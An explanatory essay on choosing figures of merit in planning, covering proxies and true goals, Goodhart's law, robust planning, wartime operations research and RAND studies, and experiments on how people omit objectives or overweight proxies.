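# Checking the figure of merit in robust planning: does the objective being optimised represent what matters?

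## What is a figure of merit, and when is it valid?

A figure of merit is the number or rule a planner uses to rank one plan above another. Engineers use the phrase for single numbers that sum up how well a device performs, such as a laptop's battery life or a processor's clock rate. Planners apply it to whole courses of action, which they might rank by the cost of each delivery, the casualties a weapon could inflict, or the years a drug adds to a patient's life. Older writing on planning uses other terms for it, including criterion, payoff and measure of effectiveness. A person can compare three options without a figure of merit, but not three thousand, and a computer cannot search for the best plan until someone has specified what counts as better.

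A figure of merit is rarely the goal itself. For example, clock rate is a fair guide to speed between processors of the same design but a poor one between different designs, so a buyer who compares only clock rates can choose the slower computer. How much the gap between the figure and the goal matters depends on the rest of the planning problem.

### The parts of a planning problem

Roland McKean's lecture *Sub-Optimization Criteria and Operations Research* (1953) gives the example of a firm that makes industrial machinery and wants to compare ways of delivering parts to its customers. Operations research is the use of scientific method to choose among means to an end. McKean was an economist at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute that did much of the early work on military planning.

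The firm's options are the delivery systems it could adopt, which are rail, a fleet of its own trucks and air freight. Constraints, such as the budget or the number of trucks the firm already has, limit these options. The firm needs a model of consequences to predict the results of each option. The model can be a computer program, a set of equations or a knowledgeable person's description of what would probably happen. The results also depend on possible futures, meaning events that the delivery planners do not control. Management may move the plant, or business may suddenly grow on the West Coast, and McKean warns that such events can overturn an analyst's answer. Finally, the figure of merit ranks the options by their predicted results.

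Either the model or the figure of merit can be wrong while the other is right. Quade (1965), in *Cost-Effectiveness*, another RAND paper, lists both failures: measures that do not capture how far a plan achieves its objectives, and models whose predictions are highly uncertain. For example, deterrence exists only in an enemy's mind, so analysts compared weapon systems by proxies such as the number of people each could kill. The models used to estimate those numbers were poor. Quade reports one analyst's opinion that, before the Second World War, a highly skilled estimator with full knowledge of the weapons and of how many people each would reach would have underestimated Soviet deaths by a factor of three to four.

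Exact casualty estimates would not make casualties a better measure of deterrence. Quade points out that a system that could inflict 50 per cent more casualties does not supply 50 per cent more deterrence, and he knew of arguments that in some circumstances the most threatening system might deter least. A planner who could measure the enemy's fear perfectly but forecast very poorly what each system would do would also choose badly.

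More data and better simulation will improve a model but won't change the figure of merit. A bad model is also easier to notice than a bad figure. If the machinery firm's model is wrong, the delivery bill will differ from the forecast and somebody will ask why. But the bill can match the forecast exactly when the figure is wrong, and the delivery department's accounts will look fine even as customers leave for a competitor.

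### A criterion is only a proximate indicator

In McKean's account, the firm would ideally project its total profit under each delivery system and choose the most profitable one. In practice, nobody can confidently trace the effect of a change in delivery on sales, revenue, costs and profit. So the researchers use a measure they can handle, which McKean calls a "proximate" indicator of what they would like to maximise. He lists several the firm might adopt. It could maximise expected profit, if it can project profit. It could maximise revenue for a given cost, or minimise the cost of earning a given revenue. Or it could consider only deliveries and maximise their volume for a given outlay.

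Each step down that list is easier to compute and further from profit. Revenue at least reflects whether customers keep buying. With delivery volume, a part that arrives late and broken counts the same as one that arrives on time and intact. A service standard, such as reaching every customer within 48 hours, is still incomplete because it leaves out how reliable the service is and what condition the parts are in. Other effects occur outside the delivery department. The firm could advertise on its trucks, which would help sales, but using trucks for some deliveries might force it to send other goods in part-filled rail cars, raising transport costs elsewhere.

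Even the goal of maximising profit does not always determine which policy to choose. McKean imagines one policy that earns more now and less later, another that earns less now and more later, and a third that has higher expected profits in every period but a greater risk of huge losses. The choice among them depends on management's attitude to risk and on how it values money today against money in five years, and nobody has ever written those preferences out as a formula.

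The true goal therefore has to be defined more loosely than any figure, as what the planner, or the people the plan serves, would want on full reflection. Usually no one can write it down or measure it in full. A proxy is a figure of merit that a planner uses in place of the true goal because it is easier to state, measure or compute. By these definitions nearly every figure in use is a proxy, including expected profit. McKean concluded that nobody can show that such partial optimising leads in general towards what we want, and he thought some of it may give "worse results than flipping coins". Yet C. J. Hitch, in a paper McKean quotes, wrote that operations researchers had rather neglected the choice of criterion and usually seemed to take the first plausible one that came to mind.

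### Three grades of validity

If no proxy is perfect, a planner has to know how good one must be for the job in hand. Write F(a) for the score that the figure gives to plan a, and G(a) for how good plan a is by the true goal. The grades of validity, from the strictest down, are these:

- A figure is valid for ranking if it puts all the available plans in the same order as the true goal does: F(a) is higher than F(b) exactly when G(a) is higher than G(b).
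- A figure is valid for choosing if its top plan is also the best by the true goal.
- A figure is valid for improving if its top plan is at least as good, by the true goal, as the status quo, meaning whatever happens if the planner changes nothing. (A tie has to count as a pass, since the status quo may itself be the best plan on offer.)

A figure of merit that is valid for ranking is also valid for choosing. Suppose the figure orders the plans correctly and a is its top plan. If some other plan b were better by the true goal, the figure would score b above a, and a would not be on top. Validity for choosing implies validity for improving as long as the status quo is one of the available plans, because the best available plan cannot then be worse than the status quo. If the status quo is no longer available, the implication can fail. For example, a firm whose rail contract has run out may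 pick the best delivery system still open to it and end up worse off than it was.

Neither implication holds in reverse. Here are four delivery plans with invented scores. The figure of merit is parts delivered per thousand dollars, and only an all-knowing observer could score the plans on the true goal.

| Plan | Figure of merit | True goal |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the present rail contract (status quo) | 50 | 50 |
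| Hire a trucking company | 40 | 60 |
| Run the firm's own trucks | 70 | 90 |
| Send one bulk shipment a month | 95 | 65 |

The figure's top plan is the monthly bulk shipment. At 65 it improves on the rail contract's 50, so the figure is valid for improving. It is not valid for choosing, because the firm's own trucks would have been worth 90. If no carrier will take the bulk shipment, the firm's own trucks rank first in both columns, and the figure becomes valid for choosing. It is still not valid for ranking, because it places the rail contract above the hired trucks, while the hired trucks are better under the true goal. If we also remove the hired trucks, the figure ranks the remaining plans correctly.

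Only the list of plans changed in that exercise. A figure is valid or invalid only for a specified set of plans, and adding one option can invalidate a figure that has worked for years. If the bulk shipment had been worth 40 to the firm instead of 65, adding it would have made the figure invalid even for improving.

The grade a planner needs depends on the use. A council that funds projects down a list until the money runs out needs the figure to rank projects correctly well below the top. A firm that will adopt one delivery system only needs it to identify the best plan. A planner with modest aims may accept any improvement, but a figure that meets this standard can still lead the planner to miss most of the possible gain. With the bulk shipment at 65, for example, the firm gains 15 points and forgoes another 25.

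### Why a figure can work until someone optimises it

Most people judge a figure by whether plans that scored well on it in the past also turned out well. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, describe the equivalent check for machine learning, which is to consider models at random and see whether the measure correlates with the goal. If it does, the measure seems to be a good proxy. The delivery figure would pass this check, since its correlation with the true goal across the first three plans in the table is 0.84, where 1 would be a perfect match. Adding the bulk shipment lowers the correlation to 0.39, which is still positive, but the top-scoring plan is no longer the best one. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the general point that a positive correlation in a reference set does not establish that maximising the proxy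 will maximise the target.

The figure can fail because the search considers plans unlike those in the record. Suppose that every delivery system the firm has tried shipped parts at least weekly, because no dispatcher would have considered anything slower. Waiting time hardly varied, so the firm could not learn from the record how much customers minded it. Waiting time is an unmentioned feature, meaning that the true goal depends on it but the proxy leaves it out. Nothing in a search for the most parts per thousand dollars keeps shipments that frequent. Making customers wait saves money and raises the score, so the search ends up among plans on which nobody has tested the figure. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this as optimisation pushing outside the range where the correlation exists, and adds that the breakdown may not be visible under weak optimisation.

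McKean illustrated a wrong criterion with a joke about a motorcycle policeman outside Chicago who kept catching the same speeder. The speeder had his car souped up to do 120 miles an hour, and in the next chase it pulled away so fast that the policeman thought his motorcycle had stopped and got off to see what was wrong. He was judging his own speed by the gap between the two vehicles, which had presumably worked well enough in every earlier chase.

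A proxy does not have to fail in this way. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) includes a benign case, in which the proxy stops being correlated with the goal as optimisation proceeds, but the goal keeps rising. In that scheme, correlation is a first check, but the behaviour of the goal itself determines whether the proxy has failed. Harder optimisation can make things worse through several distinct mechanisms, which *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sets out to separate.

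### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

The law in those titles goes back to the British economist Charles Goodhart, who told a conference in Sydney in 1975 that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once it is put under pressure for control purposes. Central banks had been targeting whichever measure of the money supply had the steadiest past relationship with national income. The relationships then broke down, most severely for the measures the banks had chosen. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), he calls the remark a "humorous, throwaway line". In 1997, the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the version most people know, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

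Campbell's law is probably older, since the American psychologist Donald Campbell published versions of it from 1969 onwards. The best-known version, from the 1970s, holds that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more prone it is to corruption and the more it distorts the process it is meant to monitor. One of his examples was school tests, which are a fair measure of achievement under ordinary teaching but become a bad one when teaching aims at the scores.

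Both laws are mainly about people who react to a measure. Goodhart explains that once a measure becomes a target, the people being controlled have an incentive to adjust their behaviour to it, and the authorities also like to show that they have met it. In the bulk shipment example in the table, the problem arises without anyone cheating or changing their behaviour, because searching for the best-scoring plan is enough to cause it. A planner working alone with a spreadsheet can therefore have the same problem.

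### Robust planning

Robust planning means choosing a plan that does acceptably across many possible futures, not only in the expected one. In *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013) describe the version they designed at RAND for deep uncertainty, when the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, the best model or the likelihood of future events. Robust planning starts with a plan, runs it through hundreds or thousands of sets of assumptions, and looks for the conditions under which it fails, whereas the traditional procedure is to predict the future and then pick the best plan for it. When RAND tested a Californian water agency's 2005 plan in 200 cases, the total cost was at least 20 per cent above the best estimate in about 120 of them. The agency settled on a plan with some extra early investment and regular updates, which cut the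 number of such cases to 25. Lempert (2025) says in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* that the purpose is to reach better decisions without waiting for better predictions.

A robustness score still depends on a figure of merit. *Robustness Metrics* (McPhail, Maier and colleagues, 2018) describes how to calculate such a score. The analyst takes a set of plans, a set of future scenarios and a performance metric such as cost or reliability, calculates the metric for every plan in every scenario, and then reduces each plan's results to one number, such as its worst case or its average. The performance metric is the figure of merit, and the analyst has to choose it before running any scenarios. The water agency's metric was the cost of supply plus the cost of shortages, so other things its customers cared about did not affect which of the 200 cases counted as failures.

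## How did planners learn that the choice of criterion can decide the answer?

Many of the early lessons came from the Second World War, when scientists advised navies and air forces on operations already under way and could check their advice against the next month's results. Morse and Kimball, two members of the US Navy's Operations Research Group, collected the group's cases and some British ones in *Methods of Operations Research* (1951). In several cases, everyone had access to the same records, and the answer depended on what they chose to count.

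### Guns, nets and patrols

Early in the Second World War, air attacks seriously damaged many British merchant ships in the Mediterranean. Anti-aircraft guns were the obvious remedy, but they were expensive and needed elsewhere, and the merchant crews had little training. After nearly a year of argument, analysts went through the records and found that gunners had shot down the attacking plane in only about 4 per cent of attacks. By that measure, the guns were hardly worth installing.

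But the guns were there to protect the ships, so the analysts compared ships that had fired on their attackers with ships that had not. Anti-aircraft fire spoiled the bombers' aim and, by Morse and Kimball's account, cut a ship's chance of sinking by more than half, a benefit worth more than the guns cost. The ships that fired may have differed from the rest in other ways, since this was not a controlled trial, but the benefit was large and appeared in both low-level and dive-bombing attacks.

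Not every device did well when judged by ships saved. Anti-torpedo nets could stop 85 per cent of one type of German torpedo and 20 per cent of another, or 59 per cent of the mix that U-boats carried. Because the nets covered three-quarters of a ship, their theoretical protection was 44 per cent. The Allies fitted them to about 600 ships. U-boats later torpedoed 25 of these, but only 10 definitely had their nets in use. The analysts calculated that the nets had saved the equivalent of between three and four ships with their cargoes. Fitting the nets had cost about twice the value of those ships and cargoes, before any maintenance.

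The officers who planned anti-submarine patrols were counting the right events in a misleading way. To compare one stretch of ocean with another, Morse and Kimball calculated a "sweep rate", the area that one aircraft effectively searches in an hour:

Q = (C × A) / (T × N)

Here C is the number of submarines sighted, A the area, T the hours flown and N the estimated number of submarines present. In two neighbouring regions Q was about 300 square miles an hour. In another region it was only about a third of that, although aircraft spent a great many hours there.

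The explanation was where the crews flew. They spent three-quarters of their hours in the zone nearest the shore and less than 1 per cent in the outermost zone, yet an hour in the outermost zone was ten times as productive. Because crews spent more than 75 times as many hours in the inner zone, it would still have produced over seven times as many contacts. An officer who saw only the contact reports might well have moved even more aircraft inshore.

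The analysts estimated that moving 2,000 hours a month to the outer zone would roughly double the region's contacts if the submarines did not change their tactics. But submarine crews there became more wary once aircraft began to appear offshore, and contacts per hour fell, though they stayed at about three times the inshore figure. Morse and Kimball add that contacts were not the planes' only value and that other considerations favoured inshore flying, so contacts per hour did not settle where the planes should go.

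U-boats sank about the same number of ships per attack whether the convoy was large or small, so larger convoys lost a smaller percentage of their ships. Comparing only the number sunk would miss this benefit, and the Allies needed to reduce the percentage lost on the crossing. The authorities enlarged the convoys when they saw this.

### The criterion problem

After the war, analysts lost this quick feedback. Watts (2017), in *Analytic Criteria for Judgments, Decisions, and Assessments*, points out that RAND was recommending weapons the US Air Force might have to keep for 10 to 15 years, and its analysts had no current battles against which to check whether they had measured the right thing. RAND's economists called this difficulty "the criterion problem". Charles Hitch, who ran the economics division, described it to a wider audience in 1953, in the paper that McKean quotes. He warned that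 calculating with the wrong criteria means answering the wrong questions, and that quantitative methods might be worse than useless to their new clients in government and industry.

The mathematician Bernard Koopman discussed the subject in an address to the Operations Research Society of America, *Fallacies in Operations Research* (1956). He used "figure of merit" narrowly, for what an operation gains, and "measure of effort" for what it uses up. A criterion in Hitch's sense is the test that balances the two and so ranks the plans. Hitch agreed in his reply, *Professor Koopman on Fallacies* (1956), that the most common fallacies in the field arose in choosing these measures. In his experience, results were far more sensitive to the criterion than to the mathematical model, yet analysts devoted most of their study and debate to the model.

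Hitch had no survey to support this, only his own experience and one published study of airport car parks. He thought it happened because choosing a criterion involves value judgements, and analysts who wanted to be scientists did not regard arguing about values as science. So some chose casually, as he had complained in 1953, and hurried on to work they liked better.

Others avoided the choice by leaving it to the customer, which Koopman had called "authorititis". Hitch objected that no self-respecting scientist would let a customer define the problem in the scientist's own field. This seems too strong, because the customer usually knows more about the aims. Morse and Kimball thought the executive in charge must help choose the measure when the choice is hard. McKean's division of labour is more workable. The customer describes the general objectives, and the researcher, who can work out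 what each measure would favour, usually selects the criterion.

"Mechanitis" means using machines as a substitute for thought. The analyst writes down every measure that comes to mind, combines them in various ways and has the computer optimise for each in turn. Then he either recommends the plan that wins most often or gives the customer all the results, which leaves the customer more confused than before. Hitch called the majority vote a fallacy of misplaced democracy, since it treats all criteria as equal. It also gives extra weight to criteria that are nearly the same. If an analyst tries three versions of cost per delivery and one estimate of profit, a plan that does best on all three cost measures will beat the plan that does best on profit, even if all three leave out the same thing.

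### The safest convoy stays in harbour

Koopman had suggested judging a defensive formation of escort ships by the probability that it keeps enemy submarines from penetrating the screen around a convoy. Hitch thought this looked like another casual choice of criterion, and he tested it by asking which plan would score best. Keeping all the ships in harbour would probably score best, because no submarine would then penetrate the screen.

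Suppose the planner adds a constraint that the ships must sail. The best plan is now an extremely dense screen. But a navy has only so many escorts, and dense screens mean few screens, so perhaps too little shipping would cross the Atlantic. The planner could add another constraint to deal with that too. Hitch stopped there, because he had enough to draw two rules from the example:

- The criterion for a low-level problem must be consistent with higher-level aims. The navy screens convoys in order to get more shipping across, so a criterion that is indifferent to how much gets across is a bad one.
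- A criterion that needs constraint after constraint to keep it from giving absurd results is suspect.

The second rule is a warning sign and cannot prove that a criterion is bad. Every real plan has constraints imposed by the world, such as the number of escorts available. A constraint is suspicious when the planner adds it only after seeing an answer that nobody would accept. Each such constraint fixes one absurdity that somebody noticed, and the next bad plan may not look absurd.

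Koopman had also separated defensive formations from offensive ones, which are meant to sink submarines, and given each its own measure. Hitch replied that nearly every real formation has to do some of both, and that optimising for each separately and then combining the answers would not work. He compared this to the statistical mistake of assuming that the average of a function of two quantities equals the function of their averages. For example, if two quantities are both 1 on half of all days and both 3 on the other half, their product averages 5, but the product of their averages is 4. Hitch preferred a single criterion that covers both purposes. Failing that, he thought the analyst should look for a formation that does nearly as well as any other on both counts, even if this means inventing a new one.

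### Sub-optimisation

The screen planner's problem is common because large organisations divide up decisions. McKean defines sub-optimisation as choosing from a relatively narrow list of options at an administrative level below the highest. A sales department might maximise sales per dollar of selling expense while a foreman minimises rejected parts. A government office might count letters written per typist. Each of them can improve its own score while the organisation does worse.

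Wohlstetter (1958), in *Systems Analysis Versus Systems Design*, describes a chain in which "one man's means is another man's objective". The Air Force had asked contractors to lay out bases compactly, with as little road and plumbing as the fire-safety rules allowed. A contractor has to accept some such goal to do the job. But a compact base also puts more aircraft within reach of a single bomb, a risk the contractors' instructions did not cover.

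Costs can be mismeasured in the same way. McKean says that the cost to a department of using its idle trucks is their value in their best alternative use, which may be in another department. Charging lower levels for what they use sometimes brings their choices into line with higher-level aims. The US Navy sold clothing to military units instead of issuing it free, so that users would take its cost into account, and soldiers who buy their own clothes from an allowance tend to look after them. But McKean doubted that soldiers would choose as well if they also had to buy their rifles and hand grenades from the allowance.

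Hitch still insisted, in his reply to Koopman, that analysts must cut problems down to a workable size. He argued that they can reach valid and useful conclusions if they choose criteria consistent with the higher aims, and that they can do this by recognising the general features of the larger problem without solving it. McKean similarly held that the sub-optimiser should use the criterion that top executives would use if they had time to examine the problem themselves.

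Morse and Kimball give an example from the second half of 1942, when British Coastal Command could use its aircraft against U-boats in several ways. Each had its own natural measure, such as damage to bases or submarines sunk. The analysts converted all of these measures into merchant ships saved per hundred sorties, where a sortie is one flight by one plane.

| Use of aircraft | Ships saved per hundred sorties |
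|---|---|
| Escorting convoys under threat of attack | about 30 |
| Patrolling the Bay of Biscay | 4 to 5 |
| Escorting all convoys all the time | about 3 |
| Bombing U-boat bases | about 1 |

Bombing the bases sank no submarines, but it delayed repairs and reduced the German fleet's time at sea by about 15 U-boat-months. A U-boat on patrol sank about 0.8 ships a month, so the roughly 1,100 sorties against the bases saved about 12 ships. A hundred sorties in the Bay of Biscay sank half a U-boat on average, which saved three or four ships, and delayed other U-boats enough to save one more. These are rough estimates, and Morse and Kimball warn that they were only part of the basis for a decision. For instance, bombers borrowed from other missions could attack bases but could not escort convoys. Still, producing the table did not require a model of the whole war, and the measure is close to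 what the Allies wanted from anti-submarine flying.

Deciding how far up the chain to look is harder. In *On the Choice of Objectives in Systems Studies*, Hitch (1960) went further than he had in 1956 and argued that an analyst may often be unable to help at low levels without also contributing at high ones.

### RAND's bombers and bases

RAND had made its own mistakes with criteria by then. In 1946 it began a study to help the Air Force choose its next atomic bombs and bombers, and the mathematician Edwin Paxson soon took charge of the main analysis. Many of those involved hoped to found a mathematical science of warfare. According to Watts, the report of March 1950 covered at least 400,000 combinations of bomb and bomber. The analysts looked for the force that would do the most damage in a single strike on the Soviet Union, given a fixed budget and a fixed stock of fissile material.

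Paxson's team ranked the bombers by three ratios. The best plane for damage per dollar and damage per pound of aircraft lost was a turboprop, a propeller plane driven by a turbine, weighing about 107,000 pounds. The best for damage per aircrew lost was a turboprop weighing about 170,000 pounds. Switching to the aircrew ratio therefore raised the recommended plane's weight by more than half. The jets that the Air Force was already buying did not rank first on any of the three ratios.

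The Air Force rejected the advice. Staff at its Air University objected that a comparison based on one strike ignored the value of bombers that survived to fly again, and that a larger budget would favour jets. The outbreak of the Korean War soon made much more money available. Watts thinks the rejection was right, and cites the jet-powered B-52, which entered service in 1955 and was still flying when he wrote. Long service is weak evidence, because a plane can be useful for decades without having been the best choice for the original job. The budget assumption was a mistaken forecast, but leaving out everything after the first strike was a fault in the criterion, which comparing a larger set of combinations could not have fixed.

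Watts illustrates another weakness of ratios with an example McKean published in 1964. One bombing system destroys 10 targets for $1 billion, and another destroys 200 targets for $50 billion. The first has the better ratio, at 10 targets per billion dollars against 4, but a country that bought it might "merely invite and lose a war inexpensively". The ratio doesn't show whether a system can destroy enough to deter an attack or win a war.

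Albert Wohlstetter began his study of air bases at RAND in 1951. The Air Force wanted to know where best to put its overseas bomber bases, given terrain, climate and similar factors, and Congress had already set aside $1.5 billion to build them. The question looked dull, and Wohlstetter nearly turned the job down. Then he realised that overseas bases would become more vulnerable as Soviet forces grew, and that the Air Force needed to know what kind of base system to have.

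His team compared four ways of basing bombers. In wartime, the bombers could operate from advanced bases near the Soviet Union, from intermediate bases further back, or from the United States, refuelling in the air or on the ground at overseas stops. If getting bombers to their targets cheaply were the only aim, overseas bases would look attractive. The main medium bomber, the B-47, had a radius of 1,750 nautical miles without refuelling, and extending this to 5,200 miles by refuelling in the air multiplied the cost of the system by ten.

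But a base close to enemy targets is also close to enemy bombers. As the work went on, the main test became whether enough bombers would survive a surprise atomic attack to strike back. The overseas operating bases were too vulnerable to pass that test. Air refuelling kept the bombers safer but cost so much that the force would have lost much of its striking power. The team recommended basing bombers in the United States and having them stop overseas only to refuel, and the Air Force adopted the plan. Quade later wrote that it had also saved a billion dollars in planned construction.

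The war in the study never happened, so nobody can check its conclusion against the outcome. Watts also relies partly on the memory of Andrew Marshall, a RAND colleague, for the claim that survival became the main criterion. The two studies are still worth comparing, because Paxson's team fixed its ratios and put its effort into the calculations, while Wohlstetter's used no complicated mathematical models and changed its criterion as it came to understand the problem. Marshall thought this willingness to revise the criterion was Wohlstetter's crucial invention.

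### Did the bombing of Germany fail?

People can disagree about the criterion for judging a bombing campaign even after it is over and the enemy's records are open. In late 1944 the US government set up the Strategic Bombing Survey to find out what the bombing of Germany had achieved. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith led the division studying the German economy, and his team judged the bombing mainly by munitions output.

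The campaign did badly on that measure. Germany's average monthly production of tanks and similar vehicles rose from 136 in 1940 to 1,005 in 1943, the year the heavy bombing began, and to 1,583 in 1944. Fighter production, which the Allies had singled out for attack, did not peak until September 1944. The survey estimated that the bombing reduced armaments output, compared with what Germany would otherwise have produced, by only about 5 per cent in late 1943 and somewhat above 15 per cent a year later. Britain's Bomber Command alone lost over 7,000 aircraft on operations, and more than 47,000 of its aircrew died. Galbraith later called the decision to bomb German war industry perhaps the greatest miscalculation of the war.

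Watts replies that factory output leaves out most of what the bombing did. Burton Klein, who had been Galbraith's deputy on the survey, calculated that by the Normandy landings of June 1944 about a third of Germany's munitions output was going into air defence. An anti-aircraft gun in Berlin counted towards output as much as a gun facing the Soviet army. By the end of 1943, almost 70 per cent of German fighters were in Germany or on the Western Front, which left the armies in Russia with little air cover. New fighters also needed pilots, and Germany lost 2,262 fighter pilots in the five months before the landings, from a force that averaged 2,283 at any one time. On the day of the landings, the Allies flew over 14,700 sorties in support, and the Germans managed barely 100 over northern France.

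These figures make a good case that the survey's criterion was too narrow. They don't show whether the campaign was worthwhile, because diverted resources are a proxy too. The Allies also diverted enormous resources into bombing, and Galbraith believed that it took far more output from their economies than from Germany's. Watts counts Germany's flying bombs and rockets as a wasteful response to the bombing, although by his own account the V-2 rocket programme began in 1934. To judge the decision, we would need to know what else the Allies could have done with the same crews and factories, which neither munitions output nor diverted guns can show.

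### The error of the third kind

Statisticians call giving the right answer to the wrong problem an error of the third kind. Kimball (1957), in *Errors of the Third Kind in Statistical Consulting*, added it to the two standard errors of hypothesis testing, which are rejecting a true hypothesis (the first kind) and keeping a false one (the second kind). Kimball worked at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States and drew his examples from real consulting work. He blamed universities for giving graduate students in statistics little or no preparation for dealing with clients.

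A statistician can calculate the chance of the first two errors from the design of the test and some assumptions about the data. No similar calculation gives the chance of the third, because such calculations take the question as given. In 1974 Ian Mitroff and Tom Featheringham extended the third error to include choosing the wrong representation of a problem. Wohlstetter would have made an error of this kind if he had given the Air Force the ranking it asked for, of overseas base sites by terrain and climate, even if the ranking had been flawless.

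Analysts kept choosing bad measures long after the warnings of the 1950s. In 1979 Gordon Raisbeck published *How the Choice of Measures of Effectiveness Constrains Operational Analysis*, a light-hearted paper built around examples of badly chosen measures that had misled an analyst, usually Raisbeck himself. He had more often put too little effort into selecting measures than too much, and he believed the same was true of many others. He advised analysts planning a study to spend more time finding the measure, even if that left less time for the rest of the analysis.

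## Why do people overlook the gap between the measure and the goal?

Hitch blamed analysts' casual choice of criteria on their reluctance to argue about values, but people without that reluctance also lose sight of what they want, and experiments have found several ways this happens. For example, a manager who judges a delivery department by the share of parcels that arrive on time may never have listed the parcels' condition among the things that matter. Or the manager may know that punctuality is only a rough guide to customer satisfaction and still give it too much weight. Or, after a year of monthly reports, the manager may talk about the on-time figure as if it were customer satisfaction. Omitting an objective, overweighting a proxy and forgetting that it is a proxy are separate mistakes, and correcting one can leave the others in place.

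### Objectives that people leave out

Benjamin Franklin wrote in 1772 that hard decisions are hard mainly because the reasons for and against are "not present to the mind at the same time". Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, measured how many relevant objectives people leave out. In each of their three experiments, participants listed every objective that mattered to them in an important decision. They then ticked the objectives that mattered to them on a master list of about 30, and marked which of these matched something they had already written. Any ticked objective without a match was one they had left out.

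In the first experiment, 62 MBA students imagined that they had yet to choose a business school, a decision they had all made in real life. On average they ticked 13.6 objectives, 7.6 of which they had left off their own lists. They also ranked their ten most important objectives, and the typical student had left out about four of these. Seventy-one per cent had missed at least one of their top five, and 10 per cent had missed the most important one.

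Students might have ranked their own ideas higher out of pride, so the second experiment had 70 executive MBA students do the ranking about a week later, when they were less likely to remember which objectives they had thought of themselves. The omissions looked worse this time. Of these students, 79 per cent had missed one of their top five objectives, and 35 per cent had missed the most important one.

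The third experiment involved 28 students who were choosing a summer internship. They had a week to think, a reminder halfway through and encouragement to consult other people. On average, they still left out 7.9 of the 14.8 objectives that they later ticked. They rated the importance of the omitted objectives at an average of 6.8 on a scale from 1 to 9, compared with 7.4 for those they had written down.

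Ticking an objective on a list is easier than writing one down unprompted, and a list can suggest new objectives as well as remind people of ones they already had. In their third experiment, Bond and colleagues added a decoy objective, the chance to mentor other employees, to the importance ratings. Students rated it only 2.9, so they weren't calling everything important. But the decoy had not been on the master list, so we can't tell from its rating how many of the ticks were due to suggestion. There was also an error in the other direction, because students were generous in matching their own objectives to those on the master list. One counted "multicultural and multidisciplinary" co-workers as a match for the chance to interact with senior managers, which made that student's own list look more complete than it was.

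Executives at a company also left out objectives that they later agreed mattered. In 1995 Keeney began helping Seagate Software work out its objectives. The disc-drive maker Seagate had formed the company from about a dozen firms it had bought. Keeney interviewed 12 executives for about an hour each, asked about customers, shareholders and other groups they might have forgotten, and then sent each of them a written list to correct. Together they named 39 specific objectives, but the average executive named 14 and only one named more than half. Only seven of the 12 mentioned making significant profits. The managers agreed that the combined list described what the company wanted, although agreeing to a colleague's objective in a group is weaker evidence than ticking it alone.

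Bond and colleagues say they have no direct evidence on whether the students or the executives went on to decide badly. A student who forgets about location loses nothing if every internship on offer is in the same city. Omitting an objective does harm when the options differ on it, and a wide search for high-scoring plans tends to find options that differ in this way, as with the monthly bulk shipment and its long waits.

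### Which prompts helped

In *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010) asked students who had just listed their objectives for buying a poster why they had missed so many. In about half of the 78 usable answers, students blamed thinking too narrowly, such as fixing on a few aspects of the choice, and in 36 per cent they blamed thinking too little.

The earlier data fitted the first explanation. The researchers sorted the business-school objectives into four categories. Students had written down 2.6 objectives in their fullest category, compared with the 1.8 expected if omissions had been spread evenly, and 0.6 in their emptiest, compared with an expected 1.4. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the effect, because even students who forgot objectives at random would have some categories fuller than others.

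The largest test of remedies used 295 MBA students, who listed an average of 6.4 objectives for choosing an internship and then received one of six prompts. Five prompts began with a warning that people typically list fewer than half of their significant objectives on the first attempt, and that the missing ones are just as important.

| Prompt | Objectives added, on average |
|---|---|
| Review your list and add any you missed (no warning) | 0.55 |
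| Warning, then add any more | 2.77 |
| Warning, then add at least three | 3.08 |
| Warning, then add at least six | 3.90 |
| Warning, then add at least nine | 4.87 |
| Warning, then add any more under four category headings | 3.56 |

Only a fifth of the students who were simply asked to review their list added anything, presumably because the rest thought theirs was finished. The warning alone led students to add five times as many objectives, and higher targets produced more. Across all the prompts, students rated the added objectives almost as highly as the original ones, at 7.2 against 7.3, which suggests that even those who had to find nine didn't pad their lists with trivia.

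Category headings helped less than the theory of narrow thinking would predict. Adding them to the warning made no statistically reliable difference. In another experiment, with 158 students, those given headings at the start wrote more objectives than those given no help (12.7 against 9.2), but later recognised as many omissions on the master list. Examples seem to have done harm. Students who saw four sample objectives, three of them about reputation or rankings, left out 10.8 relevant objectives, while those without examples left out 7.9. The samples may have kept their attention on the kind of objective they had just read. Even students given the successful prompts recognised many more objectives when they saw the full list.

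### Giving the proxy too much weight

A planner can list every objective and still go wrong when one of them has to be measured indirectly. Fischer, Damodaran and colleagues (1987), in *Preferences for Proxy Attributes*, studied this with choices about pollution control. Each participant made two sets of judgements, one with outcomes described by cost and the amount of pollution-related illness, and the other with illness replaced by an indirect measure, the level of emissions.

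The first set of judgements shows how much a person would pay to avoid illness. Combined with what is known about how emissions cause illness, it fixes how much the same person should pay to avoid emissions. In the simplest case the calculation is

justified weight per tonne = (expected cases per tonne) × (value of preventing one case)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each tonne of emissions causes 0.05 cases of illness on average and that a planner would pay $20,000 to prevent a case. Cutting a tonne is then worth $1,000 to the planner, and a filter that removes 1,000 tonnes is worth $1 million. If the filter costs $2 million, the planner should turn it down. But a planner who looks at emissions and feels that a tonne is worth $3,000 will value the filter at $3 million and buy it, losing $1 million by their own valuation of illness.

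Fischer and colleagues found that nearly every participant made this kind of mistake, giving emissions more weight than expected utility theory allows. This theory is the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty, in which an option's value is an average over its possible outcomes. When the researchers simulated policy decisions with the participants' weights, the bias caused a substantial loss.

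The researchers tested three explanations. People might treat each level of emissions as if it would certainly cause the most likely amount of illness, they might assume the worst, or they might rely on a general attitude about which objectives matter more. The third explanation fitted best. Someone who feels that health is more important than money gives emissions a heavy weight because emissions relate to health, without working out how much illness a given cut would prevent. That attitude doesn't depend on how much illness a tonne of emissions causes, so the weight does not shrink when emissions are a weak proxy for illness.

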